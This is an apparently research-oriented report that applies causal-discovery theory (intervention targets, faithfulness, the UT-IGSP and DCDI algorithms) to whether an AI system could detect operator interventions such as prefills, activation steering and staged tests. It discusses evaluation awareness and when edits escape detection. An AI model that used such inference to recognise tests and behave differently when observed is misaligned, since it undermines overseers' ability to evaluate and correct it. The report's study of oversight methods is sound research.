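# Could a learning system infer when and where its operators intervene on its inputs?

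## Interventions, regimes and targets

In causal statistics, an intervention is an outside change to the process that generates one or more variables. For example, a biologist who silences a gene intervenes on that gene's activity. Whoever analyses the data usually knows from the experimenter's records what was changed, but those records can be incomplete. Squires, Wang and Uhler (2020) point out in *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* that gene-editing tools also cut the genome at unintended sites. A laboratory may therefore not know every gene it has altered. Statisticians have built methods that try to identify the altered variables from the data alone.

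Developers of AI systems intervene as well. They rewrite part of a conversation before a language model continues it, alter numbers inside the network, stage tests, and change conditions during training. The system receives the result, usually without any record of the change. Could a trained system work out that its operators had changed something, and when and where? This is close to the problem the biologist's statistician faces, and the statistician's vocabulary applies with a few adjustments.

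### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no route along the arrows that returns to its start. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write each variable as a function of its parents and a noise term:

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

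Here $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the parents and $U_i$ for whatever the graph leaves unexplained. Function and noise together fix a conditional distribution, $P(X_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i)$, which is the variable's mechanism. If the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution of all the variables is the product of their mechanisms:

$$P(X_1, \ldots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i)$$

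A joint distribution can be split into conditional ones in many ways. The causal split is special because a change to one mechanism is assumed to leave the others as they were. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, each with an altitude and an average temperature. The two countries have different spreads of altitude, but high places are cold for the same physical reasons in both, so the distribution of temperature given altitude hardly differs between them. If the same data are instead split into temperature and altitude given temperature, the conditional distribution does differ between the countries. Methods for finding intervened variables rely on this assumption that mechanisms change independently.

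### Hard and soft interventions, and their targets

The target of an intervention is a variable that the intervention changes directly. A hard intervention makes the target independent of its parents. For example, a knockout sets a gene's expression to zero whatever the gene's regulators are doing. A soft intervention changes how the target depends on its parents without removing that dependence, as when a treatment only reduces the gene's expression. Squires and colleagues call hard interventions "perfect" and soft ones "imperfect", and *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) lists several more synonyms, including "structural" for hard and "parametric" for soft.

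Papers define hard and soft interventions slightly differently. Schölkopf and colleagues define a hard intervention as one that fixes a variable at a constant. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) requires only that the new mechanism not depend on the variable's parents, so a fresh random draw also counts. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) likewise defines a hard intervention as one that removes this dependence. The wider definition suits oversight better, since an operator may insert different content each time. Papers also disagree on whether soft interventions include hard ones. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which presents a causal theory of how to interpret neural networks, treats a hard intervention as a soft one whose function is constant, while *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure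 Learning* treats neither as the more general.

Both hard and soft interventions can have known or unknown targets. In an example from Squires and colleagues, a chemical that completely blocks a few unknown genes is a hard intervention with unknown targets. Injecting a cell with extra messenger RNA from one chosen gene is a soft intervention with a known target.

Write $I$ for the set of targets, $f^{\text{obs}}$ for the ordinary distribution and $f^{I}$ for the distribution under the intervention. The principle that mechanisms change separately then gives

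$$f^{I}(x) = \prod_{i \notin I} f^{\text{obs}}(x_i \mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}) \prod_{i \in I} f^{I}(x_i \mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})$$

The first product is the same as in the ordinary data, and only the targets get new factors. A variable downstream of a target can still have a very different distribution in the intervened data because its parents take different values, even though its own mechanism is unchanged. An analyst who lists every variable whose distribution changed will therefore tend to name too many targets.

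### Regimes

A regime is the condition under which data arise. In *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013), regimes may be places, periods or contexts, and a regime indicator specifies which joint distribution applies. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) uses an indicator with three values: one leaves a variable to take its natural course, and the other two force it to 1 or to 0. A regime label records the indicator's value for a given data point. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) covers many variables and several sources of data, called domains. It has an indicator for each variable in each domain, set to 1 where an intervention changed that variable's mechanism. It models the unknown values as flips of biased coins, with a separate bias for each variable, so some mechanisms can be more stable than others.

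Data without regime labels fall between pure observation and known experiment. Schölkopf and colleagues describe this case as data that the analyst observes only passively, but that unknown interventions have shaped. A deployed AI system is in a similar position. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats evaluation and deployment as two values of a hidden variable that has a prior probability and that the system may infer from its inputs. In the 2013 and 2020 treatments, the regime indicator is instead a parameter with no probability attached. Anyone without the label cannot take the regime as given and can only estimate its probability, which depends partly on how common interventions are.

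### A running example

In this example, three variables form a chain, $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$. Below, $N(m, v)$ is the normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and each noise term is an independent draw from $N(0,1)$. In some episodes the operator replaces $X_2$ in one of two ways.

| Regime | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | draw from $N(0,1)$ | $X_1$ + noise | $X_2$ + noise |
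| Crude replacement | draw from $N(0,1)$ | draw from $N(0,1)$, whatever $X_1$ is | $X_2$ + noise |
| Matched replacement | draw from $N(0,1)$ | draw from $N(0,2)$, whatever $X_1$ is | $X_2$ + noise |

In ordinary episodes $X_2$ has variance 1 + 1 = 2. Both replacements cut its link to $X_1$, and only the crude one also reduces its variance. Both are hard interventions that target only $X_2$. In the notation above, $f(x_1)\,f(x_2 \mid x_1)\,f(x_3 \mid x_2)$ becomes $f(x_1)\,g(x_2)\,f(x_3 \mid x_2)$, where $g$ is the operator's distribution. Ordinary and altered episodes arrive mixed together, without labels.

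As a rough illustration, let $X_1$ be a user's request, $X_2$ a model's first reply and $X_3$ its second. A crude edit inserts a reply unlike the model's usual ones, while a matched edit inserts one that looks typical of the model but is unrelated to the request.

### The operator as experimenter

Operators intervene because watching a system may not show what drives it. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, put two trained agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end. Agent A had trained only on mazes where the floor was sand when the pill was on the left and grass when it was on the right. Agent B had trained on all four combinations. Without intervention, in mazes like agent A's, both agents turned toward the pill about 99% of the time. The researchers then moved the pill independently of the floor. When they forced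 the pill to the left, agent B still went left with probability 0.996, but agent A did so with probability 0.536, because it had been following the floor.

Whenever the researchers switched the pill, agent A's input contained a pairing of floor and pill that had never occurred in its training. An analyst who saw the same inputs and had the training mazes as a reference sample would have had grounds to suspect a change. By analogy, the operator is the experimenter, and the system is an analyst inside the experiment who sees only its own inputs.

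The analogy between a trained system and a statistician is imperfect. A statistician can examine all the episodes together and has decided to look for altered variables. A trained system typically processes one episode at a time, and retains its reference sample only in whatever form training left in its weights. It may "infer" the regime only in the weak sense that some part of its computation varies with the regime. The operator can also alter that computation directly, in which case the altered data are also the reasoning the system would use to detect the change.

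A system could detect a change in its inputs without being able to attribute it to an operator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that an intervention, in the technical sense, is any suitably external causal process and need not involve human action. A software fault that garbles a sentence therefore qualifies, as does a deliberate edit. To conclude that someone made the change to run a test, a system would need some knowledge of what operators do.

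### Four kinds of oversight intervention

An oversight intervention is a change operators make to what a system receives or computes in order to test, study, train or correct it. Four kinds are relevant to the rest of this report.

The simplest intervention is to edit text. A language model reads its own earlier output as part of its input, so an operator can rewrite what the model will treat as its past. A prefill is text that someone else places in the model's own turn, which the model then continues. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses three forms: substituted reasoning that breaks off mid-sentence, a substituted opening of about 25 words for an answer, and an entire invented earlier turn. Evaluators use prefills to test whether a model will continue a harmful course of action already under way. The target is a sentence or a run of tokens,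 the word-pieces in which a model reads text. The intervention is hard if the inserted text does not depend on the conversation, and soft if the editor wrote it to fit the conversation, because the text then still depends on what came before, but in a new way.

An operator can also alter a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, without changing the text. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads a running vector for every token and adds its own results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this running total, the residual stream, as the shared channel between the network's components. In Lindsey's concept injection technique, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenter records activations on text in capital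 letters, for example, subtracts those on a control prompt, and adds the difference to the model's activations during another task. This is a soft intervention, since the activations still depend on the input. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses changes with no meaning, setting entries to zero at random or adding noise over a single sentence. The target in such cases is a set of layers and token positions.

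In a staged test, the operator supplies the whole situation, with an invented user, task or set of files. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) contrasts real user conversations with questions from mathematics and honesty benchmarks. So many variables change together that looking for a single target makes little sense, and the main question is whether a test is under way. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

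The last kind of intervention is a change made during training. Dropout, the random zeroing that Fornasiere and colleagues imitated, is a training technique that developers switch off at deployment, so in principle its presence could indicate training, whatever the prompt contained. It is uncertain how far this applies in practice, because many recent language models don't use dropout. Training also involves a grader, the process that scores the system's output. Grader awareness is a model's reasoning about that process.

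### Whether, when and where

Detection means telling whether any intervention took place. Localisation means telling when it took place, or which variable, sentence or token it changed. In the running example, detection means telling whether the collection of episodes includes any replacements, and localisation means telling which episodes were replaced, or whether the target was $X_1$, $X_2$ or $X_3$. Detection is possible without localisation, since an analyst might be sure that a tenth of the episodes are altered but unable to identify any one of them with confidence.

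The wording of an experiment can make these questions hard to separate. Fornasiere and colleagues showed models two sentences and asked which one they had perturbed. In a separate test, they showed one sentence and asked whether they had perturbed it. Because the first question presupposes a perturbation, a good score on it does not establish that a model would notice one unprompted.

### Four claims about a system

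Suppose an operator rewrites a sentence and someone remarks that the model "knows". The remark could be making any of four claims.

It could mean that the information is present in the input: altered and ordinary inputs differ enough that an ideal analyst would beat chance. This is a claim about data and involves no particular model. (With altered activations the text is unchanged, and the information first appears inside the network.)

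Inferring when and where operators intervene could mean that the system's activations represent this information. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a simple classifier they train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of training a probe on one layer of an English–French translation model to find out whether that layer represents the language of the input. If the information were missing, the probe's error would stay high.

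A third meaning is that the model reports the change when asked. A correct answer alone is weak evidence, since a model that always answered "yes, someone edited this" would be right about every edit. Lindsey also requires that a report about an internal state depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The model must also not have got the answer by reading its own earlier output.

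The fourth claim is that the information affects behaviour, which a probe cannot establish. *What do your logits know?* (2026) states that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues note that a network can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The better test is to erase the information from the activations and see if behaviour changes. If behaviour doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy of the information or have another way to produce the same behaviour.

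When operators change the input, the other three claims can hold only if the first does, since a network cannot extract a difference that its input lacks. Beyond that, one claim can hold without another. Heidari and colleagues compared, prompt by prompt, how test-like a model's activations looked with how much its output voiced awareness of a test, and the correlation was below 0.19 in each of six models. Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between how accurately models identified a prefill as foreign and how often they departed from it. Even when a model voices suspicion, this may have little effect on its answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Knecht and colleagues in which inserting or removing such statements had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

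## When the target of an intervention can be identified

Suppose an analyst knows which batch each data point came from, and which batch is the ordinary one, but not what the experimenter changed in the others. Even with these regime labels, which a deployed AI system usually lacks, the analyst sometimes cannot identify which variable was the target, no matter how much data there is.

### A test that tries every conditioning set

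The analyst has to separate the targets from variables downstream that merely received changed inputs. Conditioning does this. If $X_i$ is not a target, its distribution given its parents is the same in every batch. Without the graph, the analyst cannot say which variables are the parents, but can try every possible set. If some set $S$ makes the distribution of $X_i$ agree across batches, $X_i$ is off the list. If no set does, $X_i$ counts as a target. Squires and colleagues write the estimated targets of batch $k$ as

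$$\hat I^k = \{\, i : \text{no } S \subseteq [p] \setminus \{i\} \text{ gives } f^{\text{obs}}(x_i \mid x_S) = f^k(x_i \mid x_S) \,\}$$

where $f^k$ is the distribution in batch $k$ and $[p]$ is the set of all $p$ variables. The empty set is one of the options for $S$, and it gives a comparison of the plain, unconditional (or marginal) distributions.

With unlimited data and no hidden common causes, this test never names a variable that the experimenter left alone, because the true parents are among the sets it tries. It can only miss targets. A real target escapes if some set $S$ happens to make its distributions agree. Direct $\mathcal{I}$-faithfulness is the assumption that this never happens:

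$$\text{if } i \in I^k, \text{ then } f^{\text{obs}}(x_i \mid x_S) \neq f^k(x_i \mid x_S) \text{ for every } S \subseteq [p] \setminus \{i\}$$

The assumption is that an intervention on a variable always changes that variable's own distribution, whatever else the analyst conditions on. Under this assumption $\hat I^k = I^k$, so the data identify the targets. Running the test exactly as defined requires checking $2^{p-1}$ sets for each variable, or 524,288 sets when there are 20 variables, so practical methods use more efficient searches.

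The running example has only three variables, so every set can be checked by hand. Here is the distribution of $X_2$, the variable that the operator really did replace:

| Conditioning on | Ordinary | Crude replacement | Matched replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $N(0,\,2)$ | $N(0,\,1)$ | $N(0,\,2)$ |
| $X_1$ | $N(x_1,\,1)$ | $N(0,\,1)$ | $N(0,\,2)$ |
| $X_3$ | $N(\tfrac{2}{3}x_3,\,\tfrac{2}{3})$ | $N(\tfrac{1}{2}x_3,\,\tfrac{1}{2})$ | $N(\tfrac{2}{3}x_3,\,\tfrac{2}{3})$ |
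| $X_1$ and $X_3$ | $N(\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1+x_3),\,\tfrac{1}{2})$ | $N(\tfrac{1}{2}x_3,\,\tfrac{1}{2})$ | $N(\tfrac{2}{3}x_3,\,\tfrac{2}{3})$ |

The crude replacement differs from the ordinary batch in every row, so $X_2$ is a target. $X_1$ is not, because its marginal is $N(0,1)$ in both batches. Although the variance of $X_3$ falls from 3 to 2, it is not a target either, because given $X_2$ it follows $N(x_2, 1)$ in both batches. The test correctly returns $X_2$ alone.

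The matched replacement agrees with the ordinary batch in two of the four rows, and one such row is enough for the test to miss $X_2$.

### What an unknown target costs

Statisticians usually want to identify the targets to help them learn the causal graph. Data collected without interventions rarely determine the graph on their own. For example, the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$, the reversed chain $X_1 \leftarrow X_2 \leftarrow X_3$ and the fork $X_1 \leftarrow X_2 \to X_3$ all imply that $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent given $X_2$, and no other independence. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Two graphs belong to the same class if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures, where arrows from two unconnected variables point to the same third variable.

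Interventions split these classes into smaller ones. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs* (Yang, Katcoff and Uhler, 2018) shows how finely the classes split when the analyst knows the targets, for both soft and hard interventions. The analyst adds one node per altered batch, draws an arrow from it to each of that batch's targets, and then compares the enlarged graphs as before. With the crude replacement, the new node points at $X_2$ and has no link to $X_1$. If the arrow between $X_1$ and $X_2$ also points at $X_2$, the two arrows form a v-structure. Only the original chain has this v-structure, so the intervention identifies the right graph among the three.

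Squires and colleagues proved that, under direct $\mathcal{I}$-faithfulness, these interventional equivalence classes stay the same size when the analyst has to learn the targets from the data, so the analyst can learn as much about the graph as if the targets were known. *Bayesian causal discovery from unknown general interventions* (2023) starts from this result and considers interventions that may also change which parents a target has. Since the graph and the interventions are both unknown, the paper defines equivalence over pairs of a graph and a set of interventions.

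This approach relies on direct $\mathcal{I}$-faithfulness, which methods for known targets do not need. The assumption matters even for the crude replacement. A reversed chain could have produced exactly the same data if the experimenter had changed all three mechanisms at once and tuned the changes so that $X_1$ kept its old marginal. Direct $\mathcal{I}$-faithfulness rules this out because $X_1$ would be a target whose marginal did not change. Most people would find this explanation far-fetched even without the assumption, but it is consistent with the data.

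### The two-variable counterexample

Squires and colleagues show with two variables that the assumption is necessary. Let the true graph be $X_1 \to X_2$, with $X_1 \sim N(0,1)$, and let the experimenter weaken the link between them:

$$\text{ordinary: } X_2 \mid X_1 \sim N(x_1,\ 1) \qquad \text{altered: } X_2 \mid X_1 \sim N(0.5\,x_1,\ 1.75)$$

The variance of $X_2$ is $1 + 1 = 2$ in the ordinary batch and $0.25 + 1.75 = 2$ in the altered one. Its marginal is therefore $N(0,2)$ in both, and the assumption fails for the empty set. Now take the opposite graph, $X_2 \to X_1$, with $X_2 \sim N(0,2)$ throughout and an intervention on $X_1$:

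$$\text{ordinary: } X_1 \mid X_2 \sim N(0.5\,x_2,\ 0.5) \qquad \text{altered: } X_1 \mid X_2 \sim N(0.25\,x_2,\ 0.875)$$

Both accounts give the same joint distribution in each batch. The variances stay at 1 and 2, while the covariance drops from 1 to 0.5. An analyst with infinite data would know that something had changed but could not tell whether the experimenter had altered $X_2$ in one graph or $X_1$ in the other.

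Here knowing the target would help. An analyst who knew that the target was $X_2$ could discard the second graph, because under that graph an intervention on $X_2$ would not change the distribution of $X_1$ given $X_2$, and that distribution has changed. *Causal Network Learning from Multiple Interventions of Unknown Manipulated Targets* (2016) had already noted that unknown targets can make an intervention useless for finding the graph, and it gives its own example of a structure that can be identified only when the target is known.

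The matched replacement is a more extreme version of the same counterexample. If an intervention changes the mechanism of $X_2$ to $N(b\,x_1, v)$, the marginal of $X_2$ stays at $N(0,2)$ whenever $b^2 + v = 2$. Ordinary episodes have $b = 1$ and $v = 1$, the counterexample has $b = 0.5$ and $v = 1.75$, and the matched replacement has $b = 0$ and $v = 2$. The counterexample is a soft intervention and the matched replacement is a hard one, but this difference does not matter here.

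### Detecting a matched replacement without locating it

Applied to the matched replacement, the test names nothing. All three variables have the same marginals as before. The change is still detectable, because the covariance between $X_1$ and $X_2$ falls from 1 to 0. The reversed chain accounts for this equally well:

| Reversed chain | Ordinary | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| $X_3$ | $N(0,\,3)$ | $N(0,\,3)$ |
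| $X_2$ given $X_3$ | $N(\tfrac{2}{3}x_3,\,\tfrac{2}{3})$ | $N(\tfrac{2}{3}x_3,\,\tfrac{2}{3})$ |
| $X_1$ given $X_2$ | $N(\tfrac{1}{2}x_2,\,\tfrac{1}{2})$ | $N(0,\,1)$ |

In this version the only target is $X_1$. The fork also fits the data, with the same target. So the data could be explained by an intervention on $X_2$ alone in the original chain, or on $X_1$ alone in either of the other graphs. Neither explanation requires a change to $X_3$.

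Squires and colleagues point out that in linear models with normal distributions, the parameter settings that violate the assumption have measure zero, so settings drawn at random from a continuous distribution would violate it with probability zero. In the example, the possible pairs $(b, v)$ fill a region of the plane, and the pairs that violate the assumption lie on a curve. This is a reasonable defence when the interventions are side effects of a gene-editing tool. It is weaker when someone chooses the intervention for its effect on the marginal, as an operator does who wants an inserted reply to look typical of the model. Nature can also produce exact cancellations. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* notes that many natural systems have buffering pathways that cancel one another out and keep the system stable. It proposes a weaker assumption that tolerates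 such cancellations and still allows hard interventions to identify the graph.

An exact match is difficult with real text, because the marginal is a distribution over whole replies rather than a single variance. If the match is only approximate, the test could in principle detect the difference, though a small difference takes more data to detect.

Outside knowledge can also break the tie. If $X_1$ is a user's request and $X_2$ the reply to it, then the request came first, and both the reversed chain and the fork are impossible. An analyst who knows the order of the variables and can assume there are no hidden common causes does not need a faithfulness assumption. Comparing each variable's distribution given everything that came before it is enough. In the matched case, only the distribution of $X_2$ given $X_1$ changes, from $N(x_1,1)$ to $N(0,2)$. This is relevant to language models because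 training them to predict text gives them estimates of each token's distribution given the tokens before it.

### Turning the regime into a variable

Another approach is to put the batch label into the graph. Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, pool all the batches into one data set and add context variables that record where each data point came from. With one ordinary and one altered batch, a single variable $C$ with values 0 and 1 is enough. The analyst then runs a standard graph-learning method on the enlarged data. An arrow from $C$ to $X_i$ means that $X_i$ is a target, so the method learns targets in the same way as any other causal link. The analyst does not need to know whether the interventions were hard or soft.

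The earlier test fits into this framework because $X_i$ has the same distribution given $X_S$ in both batches exactly when $X_i$ and $C$ are independent given $X_S$. Direct $\mathcal{I}$-faithfulness then means that no conditioning set makes $C$ independent of a variable it points to. The v-structures also apply here. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) describes a changing link from $X$ to $Y$ as the pattern $X \to Y \leftarrow C$, which reveals the direction of the link if the analyst knows $C$ or can recover it from the data.

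In the matched case, $C$ is independent of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ individually, so a method that deletes a link whenever it finds an independence will delete every link to $C$. The resulting graph implies that the batches are identical, but $C$ and $X_1$ are dependent given $X_2$. This contradiction shows that there was an intervention but does not identify its target.

Mooij and colleagues describe a related limit of Joint Causal Inference. In their example, two variables are dependent in the ordinary batch and remain so when the experimenter sets one of them, $X_0$, at random. Joint Causal Inference identifies the graph if the random values are distributed differently from the natural ones, but not if the distributions are the same. Methods that assume a hard intervention with a known target still succeed when the distributions match, because knowing that $X_0$ was set at random is enough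 to conclude that any remaining dependence comes from its effect on the other variable.

Two of the framework's optional assumptions concern how the experimenter chose the batches. One is that nothing in the system influences the context. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a doctor who examines a patient before choosing a treatment, which breaks the assumption if the examination results are among the variables. The same applies to an operator who reads a conversation before deciding whether to edit it.

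The other assumption is that the context and the system share no hidden causes. In their example, an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether each plant gets sugar dissolved in water or nothing. An analyst whose records mention only the sugar will conclude that sugar makes plants grow. The analyst will make this mistake even though the coin is fair, because the toss also decides which plants get water. Edited conversations could mislead an analyst in the same way if they also differed from ordinary ones in, for example, formatting or length. The analyst would find a real difference between the batches but attribute it to the wrong change.

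### Hidden common causes

So far, every shared cause of the recorded variables has itself been in the record. A hidden common cause affects two recorded variables without appearing in the data, and it changes the kind of mistake that the test makes. Suppose that the noise in $X_2$ is a hidden variable $U \sim N(0,1)$ which also feeds into $X_3$:

$$X_2 = X_1 + U, \qquad X_3 = X_2 + U + \text{noise}$$

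The operator makes the crude replacement of $X_2$ and touches nothing else. This is what happens to $X_3$:

| Conditioning on | $X_3$, ordinary | $X_3$, after replacing $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | $N(0,\,6)$ | $N(0,\,3)$ |
| $X_1$ | $N(x_1,\,5)$ | $N(0,\,3)$ |
| $X_2$ | $N(1.5\,x_2,\,1.5)$ | $N(x_2,\,2)$ |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $N(2x_2 - x_1,\,1)$ | $N(x_2,\,2)$ |

No conditioning set makes the two columns agree, so the test flags $X_3$ as well as $X_2$, although the mechanism of $X_3$ never changed. Conditioning on $X_2$ no longer screens off the intervention, because in ordinary episodes $X_2$ carries information about $U$, and the replacement destroys that information. In the conversation version, $U$ might be unrecorded reasoning that shaped both of the model's replies. After someone swaps the first reply, that reasoning still influences the second, which then looks odd given everything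 else on the record.

In *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions with Unknown Targets*, Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues (2020) worked out what remains identifiable in this setting. They treat the graph and the list of targets as one hypothesis. A collection of batches has the Ψ-Markov property with respect to a hypothesis if it shows the conditional independences that the graph implies within each batch and the agreements between batches that the graph and targets together imply. To find these agreements, they add a node $F$ for each pair of batches, with arrows to the variables whose mechanisms differ between the two. If the enlarged graph separates $F$ from $Y$ given $W$, then $Y$ must have the same distribution given $W$ in both batches.

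Two hypotheses are Ψ-Markov equivalent if they allow exactly the same collections of distributions, in which case an analyst cannot use these patterns to tell them apart. The smallest example has two variables. In the first hypothesis, $X$ causes $Y$, a hidden variable affects both, and the experimenter altered $X$. In the second, $Y$ causes $X$, there is no hidden variable, and the experimenter altered both. These hypotheses are equivalent, but an analyst who knew that $X$ was the only target could tell the graphs apart by checking whether the distribution of $Y$ had changed. A third hypothesis, which swaps $X$ and $Y$ in the first, is also equivalent, so the target could be $X$, $Y$ or both.

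Jaber and colleagues confirm that knowing the targets does not shrink the set of graphs that fit when there are no hidden common causes, but they show that it can when hidden common causes are possible. Squires and colleagues' result, that a learner loses nothing by not knowing the targets, therefore depends on the record including every common cause as well as on direct $\mathcal{I}$-faithfulness.

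Comparing altered batches with one another can make up some of the loss. If the experimenter changes $X$ and $Y$ identically in two batches and also changes $Z$ in one of them, comparing the two isolates $Z$. Jaber and colleagues prove that the standard version of Joint Causal Inference for hidden causes cannot make all of these pairwise comparisons when there are three or more batches. Their approach also works when the analyst does not know which batch is the ordinary one, but the answer is then weaker, because comparing two batches can show which mechanisms differ but not which batch the experimenter altered.

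An analyst can sometimes find evidence of a causal effect even when there may be hidden causes. Mooij and colleagues imagine a study of whether violent computer games make pupils aggressive, where a hidden disposition might explain both the gaming and the aggression. Two context variables record whether the government has banned the most violent games and whether the school has a programme to encourage social behaviour. Suppose the ban is independent of aggression once the analyst conditions on gaming and the school programme. A hidden common cause of gaming and aggression would have broken that independence, as $U$ did above, so the independence is evidence that gaming itself affects aggression.

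More often, the analyst can only narrow the targets down to a set of candidates. *Learning Unknown Intervention Targets in Structural Causal Models from Heterogeneous Data* (Yang, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2023) studies a narrower kind of soft intervention, which changes the distribution of a target's noise term but not the target's function. If there are no hidden common causes, the paper's method identifies the targets uniquely under some technical conditions. If there are hidden common causes, it returns a set that contains every target among the recorded variables and possibly other variables.

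A hidden cause can undo the benefit of knowing the order of events. In the matched replacement, requests and replies each look normal but no longer fit together. The operator may have swapped the reply, or may have swapped the request in the record for another typical one after the model answered the original. In the second case, the original request is a hidden common cause, because in ordinary episodes it determines both the displayed request and the reply. Both cases give exactly the same joint distribution, so the mismatch is evidence that someone replaced the request or the reply, but doesn't show which. The crude replacement avoids this ambiguity because it also reduced the variance of the replies, which swapping the displayed request after the reply was written could not have done.

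## Algorithms that estimate intervention targets

Most working algorithms estimate the causal graph and the intervention targets together. A good guess at a variable's parents reduces the test to one comparison, so the algorithm doesn't have to test every conditioning set. All the algorithms below start from data that someone has already sorted into batches.

### Searching over orderings

Squires and colleagues built UT-IGSP (Unknown-Target Interventional Greedy Sparsest Permutation), which searches over orderings of the variables. For each ordering, it draws an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if the two are dependent in the ordinary data, given everything else that precedes the later one. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its candidate parents. For each altered batch, the algorithm then checks whether each variable's distribution given its candidate parents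 differs from the ordinary one, and counts the variable as a target if it does. With normally distributed data, the check compares regression coefficients and residual variances.

The score of an ordering $\pi$ is the number of arrows in its graph $\mathcal{G}_\pi$ plus the number of targets $\mathcal{I}^k_\pi$ in each batch $k$:

$$S(\pi) = |\mathcal{G}_\pi| + \sum_{k} |\mathcal{I}^k_\pi|$$

Lower scores are better. For the crude replacement in the running example, four of the six possible orderings score as follows:

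| Ordering | Arrows | Estimated targets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1, X_2, X_3$ | 2 | $X_2$ | 3 |
| $X_2, X_1, X_3$ | 2 | $X_1, X_2$ | 4 |
| $X_3, X_2, X_1$ | 2 | $X_1, X_2, X_3$ | 5 |
| $X_1, X_3, X_2$ | 3 | $X_2, X_3$ | 5 |

The true ordering scores best. With the matched replacement, the first three orderings tie at 3. The search could then return either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as the target, which is the ambiguity described in the previous section.

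Twenty variables have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orderings, so UT-IGSP can't score them all. It starts from one ordering and reverses arrows whose two ends otherwise have the same parents, since such a reversal leaves the graph's implied independences unchanged. It moves to any lower-scoring ordering it reaches and stops when it can't find one. Squires and colleagues proved that this search finds the right targets as the data grow, under a faithfulness assumption somewhat stronger than the direct version.

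In simulated linear systems of 20 variables, with 1,000 to 5,000 samples per altered batch, the algorithm missed fewer than 0.04 targets on average. Each intervention moved the mean of the target's noise from 0 to 1. With limited data, the algorithm can still flag variables that were not targets, because every comparison carries some risk of a false alarm.

### Learning a switch for each variable and batch

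Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data*, replaced the step-by-step search with a single optimisation. Their method, DCDI, trains neural networks to estimate each variable's distribution given its parents. It also has an on/off switch $R_{kj}$ for each variable $j$ in each batch $k$. When the switch is off, the variable uses the same network as in the ordinary data. When it is on, the variable gets a separate network for that batch. A second set of switches, $M$, selects each variable's parents. The score, which DCDI tries to maximise, is

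$$\text{score}(M, R) = \max_{\phi} \sum_{k} \mathbb{E}_k\big[\log f_k(X)\big] - \lambda\,|M| - \lambda_R\,|R|$$

Here $\phi$ is the network weights, $\mathbb{E}_k$ is the average over the true distribution of batch $k$, and $f_k$ is the model's estimate of that distribution, which depends on the weights and on both sets of switches. The first term measures fit. The other two penalize the switches that are on, by $\lambda$ for each arrow and $\lambda_R$ for each target. Without the penalty on targets, nothing in the objective would favor leaving a target switch off, because extra networks can never make the best achievable fit worse.

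During training, DCDI treats each switch as a probability and adjusts it together with the network weights. These probabilities usually settle close to 0 or 1. A constraint on the arrow probabilities rules out cycles. Brouillard and colleagues proved that the highest-scoring solution gives the true targets if the data are unlimited, the networks are flexible enough, the penalties are small enough and the interventions are faithful. Training may stop at a worse solution because the score has many local peaks.

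The simulations used 10 or 20 variables and 10,000 samples spread evenly over the batches. When the targets were unknown, DCDI generally recovered better graphs than UT-IGSP, except when the graph was sparse and the relationships linear. The main results measure the accuracy of the recovered graphs, not of the estimated targets.

Many real systems have feedback loops, which DCDI excludes. *SCOUT* (Turkoglu, Sethuraman and Fekri, 2026) keeps DCDI's switches and penalties but allows loops. It treats each data point as an equilibrium in which every variable's value is consistent with the values of its causes. To guarantee exactly one equilibrium, it restricts the mechanisms to functions whose outputs for any two inputs are closer together than the inputs themselves. With loops, the joint density is no longer just the product of the mechanisms, so the likelihood needs a correction term, which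 SCOUT estimates by random sampling. Another network converts noise of any distribution into normal noise.

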